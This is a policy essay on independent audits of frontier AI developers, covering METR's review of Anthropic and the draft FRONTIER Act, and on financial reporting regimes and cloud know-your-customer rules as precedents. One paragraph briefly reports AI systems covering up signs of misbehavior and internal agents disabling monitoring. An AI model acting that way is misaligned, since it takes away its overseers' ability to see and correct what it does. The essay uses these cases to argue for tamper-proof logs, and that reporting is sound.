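METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is probably the deepest examination of a frontier developer that outsiders have published. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to do the work, and that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines.

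METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied figures on training compute, staffing and AI use inside the company. Anthropic also provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and it was largely analyzing numbers that Anthropic had produced.

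The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the company's models had climbed this scale in two periods:

acceleration = (points per month since October 2025) ÷ (points per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 23 months. The ends of the interval correspond to 18 and 34 months.

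The estimate depends on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. These figures all concern well-specified tasks with clear answers, and much research doesn't consist of such tasks.

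METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would explain about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

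Outsiders learned something new from these findings. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump with Mythos, but that the scores of internal models make this hard to maintain. He also says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Much of the evidence remains secret, however. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers have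 to trust METR on one of its most alarming conclusions. They also don't know how strong the redacted evidence is, since METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the private indicators. METR said "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

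The difference mattered because Anthropic's own early-warning threshold was two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. The public report therefore understated the acceleration mainly by presenting as certain what the private report treated as doubtful. Nobody could have discovered this from the public text, and a redaction mark would not have revealed it.

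In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A company can report its survey results accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, so an auditor has to assess the method as well as check the numbers.

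### What an audit by consent can and cannot do

Anthropic let METR see unusually sensitive data and publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company weeks before its share offering. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in its offering documents that it had met the threshold. The assessment may have contributed to that decision, although the company had begun to revise its wording before the assessment came out.

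But Anthropic controlled the terms, which varied a good deal within ten weeks. For the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report. By November, METR had much deeper access and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted its findings, though Anthropic could reverse these improvements.

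Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential, and they may report little more than that a large company's accounts are fair. Investors accept this because auditors can be liable for a bad opinion and PCAOB inspectors can read their working papers. Nobody inspects METR's work in this way. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone other than the company and the evaluator it chose see the full report.

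Reviewing one willing company also reveals little about the others. Developers with embarrassing records have the least reason to invite an auditor, so voluntary audits will tend to cover the companies that need them least. METR published its criticism of the August report about three months after the report came out, and by then Anthropic had released stronger models.

### The White House Accord

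In September 2026, six companies made a joint commitment known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under it, companies maintain internal controls, independent auditors check them, and boards of directors oversee both. For instance, if a company limited what its AI agents could do on its network, an auditor would check whether the limits worked, and the directors would hear if they didn't. This resembles the system that Congress created after Enron, but companies take part by choice and no public body inspects the auditors.

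According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company might satisfy the pledge by hiring a laboratory to test its models, without letting anyone check whether it follows its own safety policy. It could face a claim for deception if it lied to customers or investors about keeping the pledge, but it would risk much less by quietly doing the minimum.

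Anthropic has gone further and begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has been a business partner of the company since 2025 and helps clients adopt Claude. The SEC generally bars accounting firms from such partnerships with companies they audit.

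Accountants also object that an auditor needs records made at the time. To confirm Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, an auditor would want the test logs from that day in February, the names of the reviewers and the decision they signed. Interviews in October would be a poor substitute, because people forget and tend to remember their decisions as more careful than they were. If a company doesn't have to keep such records, an independent auditor may have none to examine.

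AI makes this harder because the systems being examined may be able to alter the evidence. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Because OpenAI's internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, an auditor would need logs that neither the staff nor the models could change.

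In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that there is much to verify yet. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. Her point applies less to plain factual claims, such as whether a company tested a model before using it, so auditors could start with those.

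The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued for self-regulation. Supporters generally say that developers understand their systems better than officials do, that they can revise a private standard in weeks while a statute takes years, and that compulsory audits burden small firms most. METR's work at Anthropic gives them some support, since no law required it and it revealed more than California's filings have. But self-regulation also produced the August report, which METR could correct only because Anthropic let it read the private version.

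### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would make audits compulsory, create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and place developers in three tiers. Its compute threshold is evidently 10^26 operations, though the draft prints it as "10✖26".

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
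| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also, over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on internal use every three months, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

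Much of this copies California's SB 53, but the incident rules are broader. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, and perhaps most of the 80 or so incidents in California's lawsuit. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though, so companies could argue about minor cases.

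Auditors would check each year whether large developers had followed their own frameworks. They would have access to whatever records, systems and staff they reasonably needed, though the company could require them to work on site and take no notes away. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The draft is unclear about whether officials would see the full audit. One clause gives them a redacted copy, while another seems to entitle the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

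An "independent verification organization", or IVO, would assess the harder question of whether very large developers' precautions are adequate. It would report at least every six months and would have to cover models used only inside the company. Several provisions would have changed METR's position at Anthropic. An IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. It would have to describe any limits on its access. Officials could see the full evidence on request and challenge a redaction in the public version as too broad. If an IVO learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so.

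The weak point is the standard the IVO would apply. The bill treats precautions as adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but gives no number for either. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether faster drug research justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Elected officials are better placed than a contractor to make that judgment.

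A developer that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If it had unlawfully concealed something for 42 days, the length of Mythos Preview's internal use, the maximum fine would be $42 million. In California, the maximum for a single violation is $1 million. A $42 million fine would still be only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

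Stronger emergency powers in the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the company could ask a court to review it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Officials could not use any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June export controls on Anthropic, since the stated concern was foreign military intelligence.

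The draft bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. This ban would begin when the bill became law, since the draft sets no later date, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a framework or undergo an audit. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether California could keep enforcing SB 53 in the meantime. The bill also does not protect whistleblowers, who could tell an auditor where to look.

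METR's review of Anthropic seems to have relied on company statistics and staff interviews rather than customers' conversations. An IVO, however, could demand any information reasonably necessary for its assessment, and it might well ask for real conversations to judge whether safeguards against misuse work. The bill allows companies to remove personal information from the published report, but it doesn't limit what the auditor may read or require anyone to remove names beforehand.

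### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose which licensed IVO audits it. The draft neither requires it to rotate auditors nor stops it from replacing a strict one with a more lenient one, although the Under Secretary could address this in rules on conflicts of interest. An IVO would have a reason to be careful, because it could lose its license if models it had approved proved too dangerous. But the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would lack the fear of liability that helps keep accounting firms honest.

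Donations avoid this conflict, and they can be large relative to the labor audits require. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, and its study of Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. Examining five developers twice a year on four questions of that size would take about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or some 24 full-time specialists. But donors can lose interest, and those who fear AI may prefer evaluators who share their fears. A levy on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be steadier and would not tie an auditor's income to a particular client or donor.

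There is good evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, a common fund paid the fees, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

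The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Random assignment would achieve less in AI while only a handful of organizations can do the work. It would be easier to copy the practice of repeating some of the measurements. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a second assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, and would give the second examiner a right to the same internal evidence as the first.

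## How financial monitoring came to cover ordinary customers

The disclosure laws and audits described so far mostly examine AI developers. American financial regulation also requires companies to watch their customers, and its record of more than half a century shows how function creep happens in practice. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 began with reports of unusually large cash transactions. Banks and other businesses now file about 25 million reports a year under it, most of them about lawful activity. By contrast, regulators narrowed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a newer database of stock and options orders, by removing most of the personal data they had originally planned to collect.

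### From large cash deposits to suspicious customers

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act to help investigators trace the proceeds of crime and tax evasion. The Act required reports of large cash transactions. Verafin's *Deconstructing the Currency Transaction Report* (2020) recounts that Congress let the Treasury decide what counted as large, and that the Treasury proposed $5,000 in 1971. The final rule of 1972 set the threshold at $10,000. When someone deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in one day, the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) with the person's name, address and taxpayer number. The customer usually knows about the report because the bank asks for identification.

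Some people avoided the reports by splitting their deposits. Congress made this a crime, called structuring, in 1986, and the next year the Treasury told banks to add up each person's cash transactions over the day. In 1992, Congress authorized a different kind of report, the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank files when it suspects that a customer is breaking the law, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more. The 1992 law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report and protects the bank from lawsuits for filing it. After September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act added identity checks on people opening accounts. Bankers call these duties know-your-customer (KYC) rules. At a minimum, the rules require a bank to verify who a customer is, and stronger versions also require it to watch for and report suspicious activity. Officials have proposed similar rules for companies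 that rent out computing power.

Trying to avoid a CTR can trigger a SAR. Suppose a restaurant owner has $12,000 in cash and dislikes giving the bank personal details. If she deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday to avoid a CTR, she commits the federal crime of structuring, even though she earned the money honestly. The bank must then file a SAR about the deposits, and she won't learn of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that financial institutions reported more than 900,000 cases of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many bankers told GAO that customers who seemed uncomfortable giving personal information would cancel a large transaction or break it up.

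The adding-up rule also led some banks to collect information about transactions far below the limit, because a bank can't know whether a customer will return later that day with more cash. One large bank recorded who made each transaction of $500 or more, and another banker said that many banks did so for every cash transaction. Three other large banks read the rule differently and collected no such information below $10,000. The unclear rule gave cautious banks a reason to keep records that the government had not asked for, such as those of $500 deposits.

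### How a fixed number widened the net

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 limit for inflation. GAO calculated that keeping the same purchasing power would have required a limit of about $72,880 in 2023. By 2026 the equivalent was roughly $80,000, the minimum that the Cato Institute (2026) proposes as a new threshold. Today's $10,000 buys what about $1,250 bought in 1972, when the rule began, and a limit that low would have required reports on far more ordinary business at the time.

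A shop that deposited $2,000 in cash every Monday in 1972 was well below the reporting limit. If its sales have only kept pace with prices, it now deposits $16,000, and unless its bank has arranged an exemption, the bank files 52 reports a year. No legislator or official voted to monitor shops of that size.

Institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023, an increase of 62%. Inflation contributed to the increase, as did software that got better at adding up small transactions, while the shift from cash to cards pushed the number down. Using the amounts on the reports, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of them in every year from 2014 to 2023, including almost 19 million in 2023. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the total by 65%.

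A compute threshold written into law could similarly come to cover more developers as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing power halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. A rule that now affects a few of the richest developers would then affect many ordinary firms, unless someone were responsible for raising the threshold.

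Congress told the Treasury to review the cash threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not reported in July 2024. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That same month, however, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the reporting system, was expanding reporting near the Mexican border. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) explains that certain check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. That threshold is worth about $125 in 1972 money.

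### What investigators get from the reports

In fiscal year 2024, FinCEN received 20.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports from about 324,000 registered institutions and other filers. Suspicious activity reports rose to 4.8 million in 2025, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*.

Police and other investigators open only a small part of this material. Of the 167 million CTRs filed from fiscal year 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% through FinCEN's own portal by the end of the period. The share was only 7.6% even for reports from 2014, which had had the most time to become useful. These figures may overstate use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them. They may also understate it, since reading a summary on the search screen leaves no record and several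 agencies search copies of the data on their own systems. GAO combined 2023 data from the portal and most of those systems, and found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during that year.

Much less is known about how often investigators use suspicious activity reports (SARs). In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, said the banks it surveyed had received follow-up from law enforcement on about 4% of their SARs. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably higher.

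Investigators still value the system highly. About 15.4% of active FBI investigations had a link to the reports, according to RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024). IRS criminal investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025 (IRS, 2026). The main subjects had SARs in nearly 80% of their investigations and CTRs in 66.8%, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Investigators told GAO that the reports had revealed unknown bank accounts and a business owner who was defrauding a benefits program. A CTR can also name the person who carried a company's cash to the bank, which ordinary bank records may omit.

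These figures show that searching the database has become routine, but not how often a report affected the outcome of a case. A subject who runs a cash business will probably have CTRs on file, whether or not those reports helped start the case. From 2020 to 2022, IRS investigators traced the origin of about 35 cases a year to CTRs, and few other agencies keep such counts. In GAO's survey, about 90% of agencies said they could have used SARs if CTRs had been unavailable, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

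On balance, the evidence supports a higher reporting threshold, because investigators could still get suspicious transactions from suspicious activity reports (SARs) and ask a bank for the records of a particular suspect. However, about three-quarters of agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their work, and IRS investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise it without loss. They have a point, because although agencies accessed a smaller share of the reports of low-value transactions, there were so many of these that they made up most of the reports agencies looked at. Even an unread report may still be useful, since nobody knows in advance whose records an investigator will need.

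Currency transaction reports (CTRs) burden people who have done nothing wrong as well as banks. GAO used FinCEN's figures to derive an average cost of $3.40 per report, or about $70 million a year, while several banks gave figures between $10 and $81 per report. Privacy advocates told GAO that people may hesitate to make lawful but sensitive purchases, and that reporting puts communities that rely on cash at a disadvantage. In a 2021 federal survey, privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account, although the survey didn't show how many had these reports in mind.

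Critics also object to what banks report as suspicious. According to the Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), terrorism accounts for 0.013% of suspicious activity reports and human trafficking for 0.04%. The most common reasons for filing are that a bank was unsure where money came from or that a transaction fell below the $10,000 limit. Terrorism is rare, so a low percentage doesn't make reports about it worthless. The common reasons are more troubling because both can apply to someone who has committed no crime.

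### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because they had to combine records from separate markets. In late May 2010, the SEC proposed a single audit trail for all the markets. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the earlier method of combining data sources as slow, complex and prone to error.

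The audit trail follows each order from start to finish. If an investor tells a broker to buy 500 shares, the database records when the broker received the order, where it was sent, any change or cancellation, and each resulting purchase. It also covers orders that never lead to a trade, because a manipulator may place orders only to mislead others. In 2024 it recorded 154 trillion events, about 611 billion per trading day and more than ten times the volume anticipated in the 2016 plan. Automated trading generates most of these events, but the system also includes the orders of people saving for retirement.

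Before the audit trail, regulators identified customers mainly by asking brokers about particular trades, first through forms called "blue sheets" and later through an electronic version. The 2016 plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates, account numbers and Social Security numbers in the audit trail. A thief who broke in could have learned who millions of investors were and how they traded, and a government official could have looked through someone's trading without first suspecting anything.

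The SEC removed this information in stages. In March 2020 it let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on January 13, made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held. The system still gives each investor a code that stays the same across brokers. A regulator can therefore notice that one unnamed person bought shares through three brokers just before a takeover, and then ask those brokers for the name.

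Investigators lose some speed under this arrangement but keep most of what they need to detect misconduct. Some privacy risk remains. Regulators now depend on the older request system for names, and that system has drawn criticism for sending Social Security numbers in unencrypted text, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data also strengthened calls to remove the remaining codes for small investors.

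In April 2024, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a public-interest law firm, challenged the system in court on behalf of investors, arguing that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion was an unreasonable search and that Congress had never authorized it. Securities firms had more success challenging how the system was funded. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan, mainly because the agency hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the charge for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

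The SEC had expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the agency or its contractor, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until January 25, 2027. The American Securities Association, an industry group that had led opposition to the data collection, welcomed the plan. Its president said the system had been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance. Yet the government would hold the data more directly than it does now, so the industry's support makes more sense as a response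 to cost, since the plan would end the fees that firms pay.

### What widened these systems and what restrained them

Penalties push banks toward reporting too much. In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures that included thousands of unreported suspicious transactions. A bank that files an unnecessary SAR in good faith faces no comparable penalty, and the 1992 law protects it from lawsuits by the customer. Even if only one doubtful transaction in a thousand would get the bank in trouble if left unreported, a compliance officer has good reason to report them all.

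The same fear has undermined attempts to narrow the system. In 1994, GAO's *Money Laundering* found that 30% to 40% of CTRs described routine deposits by large businesses, and that most banks avoided the available exemptions because they found the procedures confusing and feared liability. Congress ordered broader exemptions that year. Three decades later, large and regional banks told GAO that an exemption took more time and carried more risk than filing the report.

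There are good reasons not to warn money launderers, but secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct, because innocent customers can't explain transactions that the bank never mentions. Customers also have little constitutional protection for these records because, under the third-party doctrine, information voluntarily given to a business generally loses Fourth Amendment protection. Outsiders also know little about what happens to the records inside the government. FinCEN doesn't track how other agencies use the data they download, although those agencies must keep access logs.

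Once the database existed, more agencies found uses for it. By 2023, 327 law enforcement agencies could search it directly, and nine federal agencies could copy its contents into their own systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection are among the heaviest users. Not all of this is function creep, since the 1970 Act named criminal, tax and regulatory investigations as its purposes, and Congress openly added terrorism in 2001. The system's coverage has changed more than its purposes. A tax investigator who looks up a shop's currency transaction report is using it for an original purpose, but in 1972 nobody would have filed a report on that shop.

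Public comment requirements have sometimes restrained financial monitoring. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that banks keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, down from $3,000. They had to publish the plan and take comments, and they withdrew it on November 9, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. The $10,000 limit never received that scrutiny as inflation widened its reach, because no one had to propose a change. If the limit had risen automatically with prices, officials who wanted wider coverage would have had to ask for it publicly.

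The audit trail's advantage was that regulators could separate names from activity and still do most of their work. Its opponents also included exchanges and brokers that faced a large and growing bill and could afford to sue. Banks complain about the cost of CTRs too, but hundreds of police agencies defend those reports, and no similar group fought to keep investors' names in the audit trail. A future SEC could reverse the changes and ask for the names again. If the exchanges have deleted the old records by then, brokers would have to resupply the information, and investors could object first.

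## Requiring cloud providers to report on their customers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To bill customers, a provider has to record how many chips each one used and for how long. Under several proposals, providers would use these records to tell the government who is training large models. These proposals are modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) duties of American banks, and they risk repeating some of the same problems.

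### The proposal by Egan and Heim

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the idea into a detailed plan. At the time, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, arguing that a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They wanted providers to identify their largest customers so that officials could restrict the dangerous ones. The government could also use these records to see which companies, including American ones, were working on the most powerful models.

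The duties would begin at a compute threshold, initially set around the amount used to train models like GPT-4. Providers would convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into operations and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, which the Treasury never did effectively with its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions.

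For customers above the threshold, a provider would verify the company, its key staff and its owners, including their home addresses, nationalities and government identification numbers. It would ask what the compute was for and watch for changes in use. It would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested signs are specific, such as appearing on a US sanctions list, but others could easily fit innocent people. For example, a startup could match the profile because a senior manager was affiliated with a research institution in a "country of concern".

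Egan and Heim also recommended penalties large enough to deter noncompliance, because banks had largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

Three months later, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined two presidential orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes identity checks for foreign cloud customers and reports on those who train certain AI models. It covers companies that rent out basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. People who only use a finished model, such as a chatbot, fall outside it.

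| | Identity checks | Training reports |
|---|---|---|
| Order behind them | Executive Order 13984 (Trump, January 2021) | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, October 2023) |
| Customers covered | Foreign customers of any size, even on free trials | Foreign customers training a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity |
| Personal details | Name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number, and IP addresses with the time of each access | The same |
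| Other information | Copies or descriptions of any identity documents used | Estimated operations, start and end dates, type of chip, security practices and past breaches |
| Who receives it | The provider, which keeps it for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it | The government, within 15 days |

All of this is metadata, but it could still reveal a lot about a customer. Payment details included credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets, and an individual customer might have to give a home address. The IP records would show when a person logged in and often roughly where they were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out the national identification numbers that Egan and Heim had wanted collected, because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

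Limiting the requirements to foreign customers would not have fully protected Americans' privacy. Providers would not have had to verify Americans' identities or report on them, but they would have had to find out which customers were American. BIS therefore expected them to collect the basic details from every prospective customer. It asked for comments on whether providers should delete the records of accounts that turned out to be purely American.

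Because of the same limit, the government would have learned nothing about Anthropic or OpenAI from the rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested extending the duty to domestic customers who use compute on the scale of frontier models. This would have made the scheme much more useful for learning about frontier AI while adding few customers. It would also have raised harder constitutional questions, since those customers would be Americans.

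### Foreign users and small firms

The identity checks had no compute threshold. A student in Nairobi who rented a small server for a website would have had to supply the same kinds of personal details as a company renting 10,000 chips. The rule also covered proxy services, which some people use to get around censorship, and a leaked record linking their name to a proxy could endanger them. A customer whose identity the provider could not confirm might have lost the account, although providers would have needed a procedure for correcting mistakes.

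BIS had good reason to want customers' identities, because foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can find out who they are. But some commenters on an earlier notice thought these hackers were skilled enough to get past identity checks. If so, honest customers would have borne most of the burden. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

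BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure counts every American telecommunications reseller. Nearly all of these are small businesses, though most probably don't resell cloud services. BIS's estimates for checking new accounts, updating the procedures and certifying them each year add up to roughly $10,500 to $82,000 per firm annually. Setting up the program would have cost about $11,000 more. These costs would be a much greater burden for a reseller with five employees than for Amazon. BIS proposed to let resellers adopt their supplier's procedures, which would have saved them some of the work.

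### A trigger based on what a model could do

A provider can check a compute threshold from its own invoices. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The number of chip-hours in a 10^26 training run is therefore

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million.

At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $140 million. A billing system could flag such an account automatically, even if the provider knew nothing about the model.

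The 2024 rule would have gone much further by requiring providers to report the training of any large model whose "potential capabilities" could help someone carry out malicious cyber activity. The examples included finding software flaws, spreading disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Almost any good language model can write a convincing fraudulent email. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition could have captured every sufficiently large model.

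BIS planned to publish technical conditions defining which models counted, which could have included a compute threshold. Until then, Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations on a large cluster. But the proposed rule also gave an example in which a provider agrees to train a model that doesn't meet the conditions, and new insights into its capabilities later give the provider reason to believe the model will meet them. The provider would then have 15 days to report. AISI's experiments with token budgets showed that even specialists with full access to a model can underestimate what it can do. A cloud company would be guessing about a customer's unfinished model, usually without being able to examine it.

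Providers could not have avoided the problem by asking no questions, because the rule's definition of "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from a company deliberately avoiding the facts. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, providers themselves would have had to determine whether customers might be training a covered model. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $140 million contract, that would be $280 million. The rule set no penalty for an unnecessary report made in good faith, so a cautious provider would have had the same reason as a bank to report too much.

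*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, urged BIS to proceed only with the identity checks for the time being. It noted that reporting on models would require BIS to determine which ones had the relevant potential capabilities. The comment was right about that problem, but its recommendation would have postponed the part of the rule that concerned frontier AI and kept the part that affected ordinary foreign customers. A plain compute threshold for the training reports would have been easier to apply and exposed fewer people.

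### From reports on training to controls on remote access

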